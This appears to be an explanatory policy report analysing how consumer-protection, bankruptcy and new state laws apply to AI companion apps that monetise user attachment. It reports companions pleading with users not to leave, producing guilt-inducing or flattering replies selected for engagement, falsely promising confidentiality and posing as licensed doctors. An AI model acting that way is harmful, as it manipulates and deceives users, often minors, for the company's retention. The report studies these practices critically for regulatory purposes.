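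In March 2026, the FTC restarted its rulemaking with an advance notice, in which it asks the public whether it should propose a rule. Comments were due by April 13, and the agency can now propose amendments or drop the matter, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have proposed a new rule.

According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the FTC asks in its notice whether it is unfair or deceptive for a seller to attempt a "save" instead of honouring a cancellation. A save is usually a discount or a reminder of what the customer will lose, but a companion's plea could serve the same purpose, so the question could matter a great deal for companion apps. The FTC's 2023 draft would have made sellers ask permission before attempting a save,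 but the agency dropped that requirement from the final 2024 rule.

Cities and states can also act without the FTC. New York City's rule requiring cancelling to be as easy as signing up took effect on October 1, 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Such a rule would help someone who can't find the cancel button, but it might do nothing for someone who feels too guilty to press it.

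### Messages from people who weren't interested

In the cases closest to companion AI, a person pays because of a false sign that someone cares about them. Match.com users without a subscription could not read messages or see who had sent them. When they received a message, Match sent them an advertisement such as "You caught his eye and now he's expressed interest in you."

In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), the FTC alleged that in some months, more than half of the instant-message approaches and "favorites" on Match's site came from accounts that Match had identified as fraudulent. Match held back emails from suspicious accounts if the recipient was a subscriber, but delivered them to non-subscribers. Between June 2016 and May 2018, it delivered about 4 million such messages to 2.25 million non-subscribers.

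By Match's own analysis, people bought 499,691 subscriptions in that period within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement for a fraudulent message. This is much stronger evidence linking a social signal to revenue than anyone has published about companion apps. Still, some of those people would have subscribed that day anyway. A comparison with similar users who received no advertisement would show how many sales the advertisements caused.

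In March 2022, a federal judge in Texas dismissed the FTC's two claims about the messages, citing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 protects online services from liability as publishers of information that someone else provides. The judge regarded the scammers' messages as the source of the harm and Match's automatic emails as neutral tools for passing them on. Goldman, in *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)*, calls the decision "a rare and surprisingly bad loss" for the agency.

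The rest of the case ended in August 2025, when Match agreed to pay $14 million without admitting liability. According to the FTC, the settlement covers a misleading guarantee of six free months, lockouts after billing disputes, and a difficult cancellation process. Chen and Hiniker present the resulting order as a response to the "someone likes you" messages, but the court had dismissed those claims three years earlier.

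The evidence about cancelling included an internal Match presentation that described the process as "hard to find, tedious, and confusing" and as taking more than six clicks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Swipes Left on Match Group's Deceptive Advertising and Cancellation Practices*. Match must now offer a simple way to cancel. The FTC obtained both money and conduct terms on its theory about cancelling, but neither on its theory about false romantic interest.

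A companion company would probably find it harder than Match did to rely on Section 230. The judge in the Match case stressed that the FTC "does not allege Match created or manufactured fraudulent accounts." A companion's messages, by contrast, come from the company's own model. The defence might be stronger if another user had written the character, but the model would still have generated the messages.

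### Messages that a company wrote itself

NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, let users post prompts on social media and receive anonymous replies. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney alleged that, after the app failed to attract much interest, the company began in 2022 to send users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from friends. One read, "I've had a crush on you for years and you still dont know lmao".

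A button below each message, labelled "Who sent this?", led to NGL Pro. The subscription at first cost $9.99 a week, or about $520 a year, and many buyers didn't realize that the charge would recur. Subscribers never got the sender's name, only hints such as the time of the message and the type of phone. BBB National Programs' *Old MacDonald Had an Engagement Farm* notes that even the hints about real senders appeared to be false.

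As in the Amazon case, some of the best evidence against NGL came from inside the company. The FTC quotes a co-founder who wrote "These ppl addicted" about users who shared their link every day and received only fake questions. When customers complained about the charges, NGL's product lead wrote, "Lol suckers." Apple had also warned NGL about its app's attempts to manipulate people into unwanted purchases.

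The regulators alleged that NGL had deceived users about who sent the messages and what subscribers would learn, broken ROSCA, and unfairly marketed its anonymous messaging app to minors. They also alleged that it had violated children's privacy law and made false claims about its AI moderation. In 2024, NGL agreed to pay $5 million and keep under-18s off the app. It must also get express consent for subscriptions, remind people about recurring charges and offer a simple way to cancel.

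The settlement also bars NGL from misrepresenting messages as coming from a live person, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Reaches Settlement with NGL Labs Over Children's Privacy & AI*. In 2025, the FTC pursued similar claims against Sendit, another app, accusing it of deceiving users about messages and subscriptions. Officials appointed by both parties have therefore supported this theory.

A regulator could easily use this theory against a companion app that passed off its characters as real people. Most apps don't, so their messages are harder to challenge. Seewa's automatic "I miss you" email brings people back to a paywall much as NGL's fake crush did, but someone who designed a character on Seewa knows that software sent the email. A regulator would have to claim that the email misrepresented the companion's feelings rather than the sender's identity.

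### Europe's ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article doesn't require a false statement, a payment or an injury. Its wording could plausibly cover someone who gave up an evening because a companion begged them to stay. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

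The article is much narrower than this wording suggests, because it applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a companion is not spread to the public. Character.AI looks more like a platform than an app with a single private companion does, because its users publish characters for others to try. Even then, a company could argue that the Act covers its published characters but not its private chats. Small companies are also generally exempt, and that would include a one-person business like Seewa.

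The second paragraph of Article 25 excludes practices that European law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers. That exclusion covers most of what a company does to sell a product to consumers or keep them paying for it. The Commission may issue guidelines on particular designs, including services that are harder to leave than to join, but the exclusion would still apply.

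In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because anyone could buy the site's blue checkmark, which misled people about whether X had verified who was behind an account. The checkmark was a false social signal on a public platform, which makes it closer to Match.com's advertisements than to a plea from a companion AI.

For a companion app, the older directive on unfair commercial practices may be more useful. Its definition of a transactional decision includes deciding whether to keep a product or exercise a right under a contract, so the definition can cover a failure to cancel. When judging whether a practice is aggressive, authorities must also consider any disproportionate barriers to ending a contract.

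The directive bans traders outright from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. A companion that says it will stop existing if its user cancels makes a similar appeal. The ban wouldn't apply directly, because the character isn't the trader and the user is leaving rather than buying. But it shows that European law already treats some appeals to pity as unfair, whether or not the consumer can see through them.

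### A plea on the cancellation page

Suppose a woman pays $9.99 a month for a companion and opens the cancellation page ten days before her next payment. A message from the companion appears: "Don't leave me." The cancel button still works. She returns to the chat, talks for twenty minutes and cancels the next day, so the company never charges her again.

"Don't leave me" is hard to challenge under the American deception test because it is a request, which can't be true or false. The FTC would have to argue that it implies a false claim, perhaps that the companion will suffer if the user leaves, and that a reasonable adult would believe this of software. But people can be moved by a plea without believing it, just as they cry at films. Advocacy groups included concerns about simulated emotion when they complained to the FTC about Replika in 2025.

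The lack of a charge would not defeat a deception claim, since the FTC doesn't have to prove injury. The plea could also be material, because it changed what she did. The FTC could use the company's own A/B tests to show that the plea keeps people in the chat, but it would also need interviews or surveys to show that they stayed because of a false belief.

Substantial injury is the hardest element of the unfairness test to prove here. The woman lost twenty minutes, and she may have enjoyed them. Any guilt or upset she felt ordinarily wouldn't count under the FTC's policy. Small harms to many people can add up, but in De Freitas's experiment, pleading kept people only 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If 5,000 people responded to the plea in the same way, they would lose about 36 hours in total, which a regulator would struggle to call a substantial injury.

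The FTC would also struggle to show that she couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury, because she could have pressed the button. It might reply that the company had used her attachment to obstruct a free choice, as the salesmen at the Arthur Murray dance studios did. That comparison would be stronger if the plea came back every time she reached for the button. The company would also have trouble naming a benefit that required it to interrupt a cancellation, but the FTC must prove an injury before it can weigh that injury against any benefits.

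Small changes to the facts would make the case much easier:

| What changes | Best argument in the US | What the FTC would need |
|---|---|---|
| She has to answer the companion before the cancel button works | ROSCA, because cancelling is no longer simple | A recording of the screen |
| The companion says her saved memories will vanish tonight, but the company keeps them | Deception | The company's data records |
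| The plea leads her to put off cancelling, and she pays for another month | Unfairness, and possibly ROSCA | Evidence that the plea caused the delay |
| The companion threatens suicide and she needs medical care | Unfairness, as an extreme case of emotional harm | Chat logs and medical evidence |

For the extra month, the company might already have the evidence. Suppose 10,000 subscribers open the cancellation page and the app shows the plea to a random half. If 4,000 of the 5,000 who don't see it cancel, compared with 3,500 of the 5,000 who do see it, the plea has kept 500 subscribers, who pay about $5,000 in the next month.

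The company would argue that these 500 people had changed their minds, as customers do after an ordinary discount offer. Some probably would be glad they stayed. The FTC could check how many cancelled a month later, asked for refunds or said they regretted staying. It could also demand employees' messages about the test, which might be as revealing as the ones it found at Amazon.

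## Legal action against companion companies

No American court appears to have ruled on whether a company may design an AI companion to deepen users' attachment for profit. Families, regulators and advocacy groups have used general laws against companion companies, and some have challenged this practice directly. Governments have mostly cited problems that are easier to prove, such as missing age checks, broken privacy promises and characters that claim to be doctors.

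### Replika in Washington and Rome

In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project sent the FTC a 67-page complaint about Replika. The groups accused the app's maker, Luka, of using misleading testimonials in its advertising and overstating what research had found about the app's benefits. They also argued that Replika's companions became intimate with new users very quickly, encouraged dependence and promoted paid upgrades at emotionally charged moments.

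The allegations about Luka's advertising would be much easier to prove than those about dependence. The FTC could compare the advertisements with the studies they cite, but a case about dependence would raise the same problems of proving injury as a case about a plea on a cancellation page. The agency doesn't have to act on outside complaints, and it does not appear to have taken any public action on this one.

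Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data, explained its practices poorly and had no working age check, even though the company said minors could not use the app. Luka could correct all three failings and still train its companions to maximize user retention.

The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model, which could address monetized attachment more directly. European law requires a company to specify why it is using personal data. If a company uses people's conversations to learn which replies keep users from leaving, a regulator could ask whether it told users about that purpose and had a legal basis for it.

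### The FTC's questions about engagement

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information for its inquiry into companion products. Luka and Chai did not receive orders. The agency can issue such orders without accusing a company of breaking the law, and an official of each company must swear to the answers.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required companies to describe every way they make money from companions, and to include any link they had found between revenue and measures of engagement. The FTC also asked for their plans to make chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors.

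The companies must list features designed to increase use and features that "did or are likely to" increase it. Under the second category, if an A/B test showed that a possessive model kept people chatting, the company would have to disclose that effect even if it hadn't intended the model to be possessive.

Other questions from the FTC could help separate the possible causes of clinging. It asked for the 100 most popular characters in each age group, with one list ranking them by average chat length, and for the instructions behind the top 25. It also asked how companies train their models, which safety measures they considered, and why they rejected any of them. If a company tested a companion that simply said goodnight, then dropped that design because people chatted less, its answer should show this.

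The FTC asked for monthly revenue by source and age group, which would not show whether a few heavy spenders provide most of the revenue. It also asked for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of time spent. In an app with 12 million users, 600,000 people are above the 95th percentile, and that percentile gives only the minimum time they spend.

The companies had 45 days to respond, but the FTC does not appear to have published a report. Its earlier study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. The FTC will present confidential business information in any report in aggregate or anonymously, so the public may not learn which company did what.

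### The Garcia suit

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She argued that Character.AI had designed its characters to seem human and draw children into dependence, so the suit directly challenged the pursuit of attachment. It also included simpler claims about missing protections for minors.

In May 2025, the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to continue. Product-liability law holds companies responsible for defective products, but it generally doesn't cover ideas, such as those in a novel. Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

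A missing age check is easy to classify as a matter of product design rather than expression. A chatbot's plea for the user not to leave is harder to classify, because the words are expression but a reward model that scores such pleas highly is arguably part of the app's design. A trial could have tested that argument and might have made public internal records like those that helped the FTC against Amazon.

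In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms. The cases therefore produced no verdict on whether the characters' design had contributed to Setzer's death, and no ruling on whether a company is liable for cultivating attachment.

### Suits by states

Garcia's suit also prompted several states to investigate Character.AI. They found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

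Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, mainly over harm to children and the company's handling of their data. The state can therefore rely heavily on weak age checks and on what characters said to minors. Emotional manipulation is secondary, and a court could rule for Kentucky without deciding what level of emotional attachment is excessive.

Pennsylvania's suit concerns characters that presented themselves as licensed medical professionals. This is probably the simplest legal theory anyone has used against a companion company, because the state can check a screenshot of the claim against its own licence register and doesn't need to show that any user became dependent. For the same reason, winning would do little about characters that profess love for users but don't claim to hold a licence.

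Florida has sued OpenAI, whose main product is a general assistant. To prove that OpenAI pursued attachment, a state would have to distinguish people who return to ChatGPT for companionship from those who return for help with work. Records of the 2025 GPT-4o update would be an obvious source of evidence, since daily return rates reportedly influenced which version OpenAI released.

Character.AI's bankruptcy complicates the states' lawsuits against it. Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits, but governments can continue to enforce consumer-protection law. However, a state that wins a penalty has to seek payment alongside the company's other creditors. The states also have to worry about who buys the product and what the buyer may do with it.

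### What users told the characters

Character.AI wants to transfer many of the private chats users have typed into its app over the years to a new owner. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) adds that the data includes IP addresses, location-related metadata and risk scores the company assigned to users it had flagged.

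People had reason to think these conversations would stay private. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), California quoted a privacy policy in which the company told users that it did not sell personal information. Jones recounts that when two consumer groups tested a "therapist" character, it also told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, found that a chatbot had called itself "a safe, confidential space" and promised not to share anything without permission (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). A promise of confidentiality is much easier to challenge as deceptive than "I missed you", because a regulator can compare it with what the company does with the data. The promise is also plainly material, since many people would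 not tell a character about an eating disorder or an affair if they expected a stranger to buy the transcript.

The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), but the Trustee called the policy "ambiguous". What the policy allows matters because of a rule Congress added to bankruptcy law in 2005. If a bankrupt company's policy prohibits transferring personal information, the company can sell that information only in a way consistent with the policy or after a further review. In that review, an independent privacy ombudsman advises the court, which must consider the terms of the sale and whether anyone has shown that it would break other laws.

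### The states' objections

On October 14, 2026, two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that any sale had to address safety and privacy. They set nine conditions for a buyer, including honouring users' choices to opt out (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). They were also concerned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors' access.

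The states' first formal objections were to the auction rules. At a hearing on October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule them once Character.ai had made some revisions (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). He also encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman but did not yet require one. Disney was then the only named bidder, and its licence did not include the chats.

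The company then published a standard 48-page contract for prospective buyers of the app. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that it contained none of the states' nine conditions. Under the contract, a state investigation would not count as the kind of serious problem that might let a buyer withdraw.

By November 18, the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). Before any sale, the ombudsman must report to the court on privacy problems and possible protections (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026). The appointment was a victory for the states, although an ombudsman can only give advice.

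In late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed sale to Smirks and Pangs. They argued that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that contain sensitive data or that people wrote as minors, and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards state law requires. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude children's conversations from the sale.

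They objected that the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit how it could use or resell the data, Hong reports. The buyer also would not have to respect requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026).

The states had won some of what they wanted before the final hearing:

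| What the states wanted | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Different auction rules | The judge overruled their objections |
| A privacy ombudsman | The court ordered the appointment of one |
| No sale of children's chats | The company says under-18 accounts won't transfer, but the court has not ruled |
| A buyer bound by the old privacy promises | Smirks and Pangs says it will keep high standards, but the court has not ruled |

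Shannon will consider the sale itself on December 7 and 8. If the court rejects the privacy objections entirely, the buyer could get the chats with few limits beyond ordinary privacy law. If it approves the sale with conditions, those conditions could bind the buyer, which its public assurances do not.

### What leaving out children's accounts would miss

The company's promise not to transfer under-18 accounts only partly meets the states' most urgent demand. A girl who joined Character.AI at 16 and told a character about harming herself could now be 19. Her account would belong to an adult, so it could transfer along with everything she wrote at 16. The account of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 could also transfer unless the company had detected the false age.

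Excluding accounts also wouldn't remove what the company's AI models had already learned from them. Jones argues that Shannon should pause the sale of the data and the models until the court knows how Character.AI built them, because the company may have had no right to collect some of the data. The company's continuing losses make a long pause difficult.

A good argument for transferring adults' chats to the new owner is that someone who has talked to a character for two years may not want it to lose the record of their conversations. Deleting every conversation would protect privacy but cause some users the kind of loss people describe when a companion shuts down. Asking each adult to choose between transfer and deletion would respect both interests, though it would take time and some people would never answer.

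A ban on reselling the chats would still let the buyer label them for engagement. Chai's engagement labels required only saved conversations, so a buyer with Character.AI's archive could label millions of replies the same way without collecting new data. There is no public evidence that Smirks and Pangs plans to do this. To prevent it, the court would need to limit how the buyer trains models on the chats as well as who may receive them.

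### The FTC's theory about steering

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which did not target companion apps. The agency warned companies whose chatbots produce answers reflecting "ideological objectives", according to Rozen and Godoy (2026) in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency was also concerned about companies that "alter or steer" their models to comply with laws in Colorado and other states.

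Keith Fentonmiller sets out the theory in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). Companies advertise their chatbots as helpful, so users expect the most accurate answers the model can give. A company is likely deceiving users if it steers the model toward an objective they wouldn't expect and doesn't tell them.

This reasoning could also cover a hidden engagement objective. Suppose a company advertises a companion that is "always on your side" but uses a reward model to pick the replies most likely to keep people chatting. When a user says goodnight, the companion replies "You always leave when I need you" instead of "Sleep well" because more people respond to the first message. The user believes the companion supports them, while the company has concealed an objective that can work against them.

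In one respect, this is a better deception case than the FTC's own examples. People disagree about which political answers are biased, but training records could show whether a company had rewarded its model for keeping users in the chat. The FTC would argue that the company had misrepresented what the product was built to do, and would not need to prove that the plea was false.

But the theory depends on what users expect. The proposal concerns accuracy, and someone who chooses a jealous vampire as a companion isn't looking for accurate answers. Many adults also assume that apps try to hold their attention. The FTC would need evidence that a particular advertisement or omission misled reasonable users, and that the truth would have mattered to them.

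An experiment could help show whether a companion company's hidden objective affects users' decisions to subscribe. Researchers could show the same sign-up page to 2,000 people and tell a random half that the company selects replies to prolong conversations. If 100 people in the uninformed group subscribed but only 60 in the informed group did, the hidden objective would clearly matter to their decision. If 98 people in the informed group subscribed instead, the company could argue that users already knew or didn't care.

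Even a successful case might leave the objective in place. A company can usually correct a deceptive omission by disclosing what it left out, so it could add a line such as "Our characters are designed to keep you engaged" and change nothing else. Some people would leave or become more wary, but others would stay, as the woman on BIMOBIMO did.

The theory could also discourage improvements, because training a companion to accept goodbyes or to stop encouraging self-harm also alters its output. A company could defend these changes by disclosing them or showing that users would expect them, but the FTC has warned specifically about changes made to satisfy state laws. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes the risk for developers who make such changes without clearly disclosing them.

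The public comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final policy statement. Such a statement would only explain how the agency interprets existing law, and a court could reject that interpretation the first time the FTC tried to use it.

### The free-speech objection

Fentonmiller argues that the proposal conflicts with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games have full constitutional protection even though they are interactive and sold for profit. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as editorial judgement. On this view, a company's decisions about how a chatbot talks deserve similar protection.

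Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". They want the FTC to return to protecting consumers.

The objection is at least as serious for companion apps as for general assistants, because much of what companions produce is fiction. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and nobody expects them to disclose that purpose. A jealous companion character may be unpleasant because the story calls for it, as in a novel. If the FTC could punish a company whenever a character's lines served an undisclosed purpose, it would have enormous power over fiction.

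The best reply to a First Amendment objection is that the government can regulate what a company tells its customers about a product without deciding what the characters may say. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. If a company claims that its companion puts users' wellbeing first while training the model on retention alone, the FTC can challenge that claim without requiring any change to a character such as a jealous vampire.

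*Moody* also leaves open a second argument, because the majority said it was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", without any independent standards for content. Chai's 2023 reward model resembled such a system, since it scored replies by predicting what users would do. A company that uses such a model may have trouble explaining what idea its selection of replies expresses. Meta had annotators compare replies, so it could more plausibly describe its choices as editorial.

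The Supreme Court left that question open, so the argument could fail. In the Garcia case, Conway declined to hold that the characters' output was protected speech, but only at an early stage, and the case settled before a higher court could consider the issue. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, so concern for children would not automatically justify a restriction on what characters say.

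A rule against pleading by companions would therefore be much more vulnerable than a rule against false claims about how a company trains them. Another difficulty with the FTC's July proposal is that judging accuracy can require officials to decide which answers to disputed questions are true. To prove that a company hid an engagement objective, officials would only need to show what it rewarded in training and what it told its users.

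## Laws written for companion chatbots

A legislature can set rules for companion AI without proving that any company deceived or injured its users. State legislators in the US had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the technology think tank ITIF that criticizes many of the bills. The bills that have become law mostly regulate what a companion shows or tells its users, not what the company rewards in training.

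### What counts as a companion

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, game characters that can't talk about much besides the game, and simple voice assistants.

New York's first companion law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, has a narrower test. As Rijo explains, it covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses nearly the same test. Because a product has to do all three things to qualify, a company might avoid the law by stopping its characters from asking unprompted emotional questions, even if they could still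 beg users not to leave.

California's definition, by contrast, could cover too much. Trade groups asked whether a chatbot that runs practice job interviews meets a "social need". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) says the phrase refers to belonging, as in friendship, romance and family. The committee also wanted to include general assistants, since some people have fallen in love with ChatGPT. That reason is sensible, as six of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had their AI relationship with a general assistant. But including general assistants leaves companies to guess when one has become a companion.

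### Notices, hotlines and breaks

The Washington State Legislature passed its companion chatbot law, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), in March 2026. That law and Oregon's take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| | California SB 243 | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users it is AI | Known minors, and anyone a reasonable person's standard suggests would be misled | Everyone, at the start and every three hours (every hour for minors) | Minors, and others if a reasonable person would think it was human |
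| Have a protocol for suicide and self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remind minors to take a break | Every three hours | No | Every three hours |
| Limit manipulative engagement | No | For minors | For minors |
| Let injured users sue | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation | Yes, under the state's consumer protection act | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation |

New York's 2025 law also requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

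A crisis protocol could save lives, but it has little to do with whether a company profits from attachment. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services. The number will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean an app has many users in distress or that it detects distress reliably.

Telling people that a companion is software is unlikely to weaken their attachment much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), quotes researchers who found that users are often fully aware that the companion is software and still find the relationship meaningful, as the woman on BIMOBIMO did.

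Most conversations will end before a break reminder appears. Character.AI users average about two hours a day on the app, according to the California committee's 2025 analysis, so a typical user wouldn't reach the three-hour reminder even in a single sitting. A teenager who chatted for 50 minutes four times a day would spend more than three hours on the app and might never see a reminder.

A company could comply with all of SB 243 while using Chai's 2023 reward model unchanged. It could even reward replies that kept teenagers chatting after the break reminder.

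The right to sue is the law's strongest feature, but users can sue only over breaches of the duties it contains. Trade groups objected that a company could face lawsuits over a notice delayed by a glitch. If 10,000 teenagers missed one reminder each, damages at $1,000 per violation would come to $10 million. But each teenager would first have to show an "injury in fact", which a late reminder would rarely cause.

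### The rule that California dropped

An early version of SB 243, from July 2025, went much further and would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". This pattern of rewards closely resembles the variable-ratio schedule used in slot machines and loot boxes. The committee gave an unsolicited "I miss you" message as an example.

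The same sentence would have covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", for adults as well as children. Chai's published method would have been hard to defend under that rule, because its purpose was to lengthen conversations. But the wording was too broad to work well, since a companion that tells better jokes also encourages people to use it more. Because a language model's replies vary, nearly any companion will also give an especially warm reply at unpredictable moments.

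The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to SB 243 on free-speech grounds. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), the group argued that courts would require the state to show that it had a compelling interest and that the rule was narrowly tailored. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what adults could experience.

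By September, legislators had dropped the reward ban, along with independent audits and the duty to report how often chatbots themselves raised the subject of suicide. According to *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025), a republished TechCrunch article, state senator Becker said of the amendments in general that the bill now addressed the harms without requiring things that were technically infeasible or "a lot of paperwork for nothing". The free-speech objection or industry opposition could plausibly have led legislators to drop that ban, but neither the article nor the official analysis gives a specific reason.

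### Pleas, praise and presents

Oregon revived the idea in 2026, but only for users a company knows or has reason to believe are minors. The company must take reasonable measures to stop its companion from giving these users rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with it. The rule applies whether the rewards arrive "on a variable schedule or otherwise", so it could cover the daily coins that Linky and Replika give out.

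Oregon's rule comes close to regulating the training objective, but it covers rewards for the user, not for the model. When a reward model gives "You always leave when I need you" a high score, the user receives no reward. But if the reward model favoured praise because praise kept teenagers chatting, the praise might count as an affirmation, and the training records would be good evidence of the company's purpose.

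Both states also regulate what a companion says when a minor wants to leave. Oregon's law covers "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, and Washington's has a similar clause. Both clauses apply whether the chatbot learned to plead from an engagement reward or from romance novels in its training data.

These clauses are much easier to enforce than a general ban on exploiting attachment. An inspector could open an account as a 15-year-old and repeat the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, saying goodbye 200 times and counting the pleas to stay. A company that trained its chatbot on engagement and never ran such a test would have trouble claiming to have taken reasonable measures.

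Washington's law lists seven other manipulative techniques. One is prompting a minor to return for companionship, which would cover messages like Seewa's "I miss you" emails. Another is excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use. The law also targets romance, isolation from family and friends, keeping secrets from parents, and discouraging breaks.

The last prohibited technique on the list, and the one most directly concerned with revenue, is soliciting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A character that told a teenager it would leave unless they bought it a ring would clearly break this rule. A quarrel like the one on BIMOBIMO might not break it, even if the user were a minor, because the boyfriend character never asked for money and only started a fight that used up the free messages.

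In both Oregon and Washington, a company could still train on engagement and filter out the forbidden replies. The training would then favour whichever permitted replies kept people chatting longest. In De Freitas's experiment, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say kept people chatting longer than a hurt plea did. The hint relies on curiosity, so Oregon's clause on guilt and sympathy doesn't cover it. Washington might be able to challenge it as a statement designed to discourage breaks, but would also have to show that it prolonged an emotional relationship.

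These laws could therefore make companions less upsetting without making them easier to leave. Williams and colleagues saw a similar substitution when they filtered harmful conversations out of their chatbot's training data.

### Reasonable measures or none at all

The phrase "reasonable measures" matters because nobody can fully control a language model's output. If a companion chatbot sent a pleading reply to one in every 10,000 goodbyes, and minors said goodbye to it 200,000 times a day, it would send 20 such replies a day. A company that tested its model carefully could defend those replies as rare failures, but each would be a violation under a rule that simply required the company to prevent them.

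California's SB 300, a bill that was before the Assembly in July 2026, would replace the duty to take reasonable measures with a duty to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for known minors. Trade groups argued that this would treat a careful company like one that had taken no precautions. The committee replied that the prospect of so much liability "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors."

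The reply is persuasive for explicit material, which a child's product has no need to produce. But a strict duty covering emotional language would probably lead companies to make characters colder in general, because that is the safest way to avoid an occasional plea. Some people would welcome this change, but users would lose some of the comfort they value.

### New York's ban and California's time limits

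New York went further on October 28, 2026, when its governor signed a law banning twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the banned features include suggesting to a minor that the companion is human, implying that it has a relationship with the minor, making emotional appeals and using flattery. The ban on implying a relationship removes most of what makes the product a companion, whereas Oregon's law mainly restricts how a companion behaves within the relationship.

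New York's attorney general can sue companies that break the state's law on unsafe chatbot features for minors. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that penalties could include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. Attorney General Letitia James, who sued Valve over loot boxes, helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

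A company could still train on engagement, but it would have to keep suppressing prohibited behaviour that its own reward encouraged. OpenAI's 2025 update suggests that rewarding users' approval can make a model more flattering, and New York prohibits flattery. The company might find it cheaper to change the reward for its young users, or to bar them from the app and keep the reward for adults.

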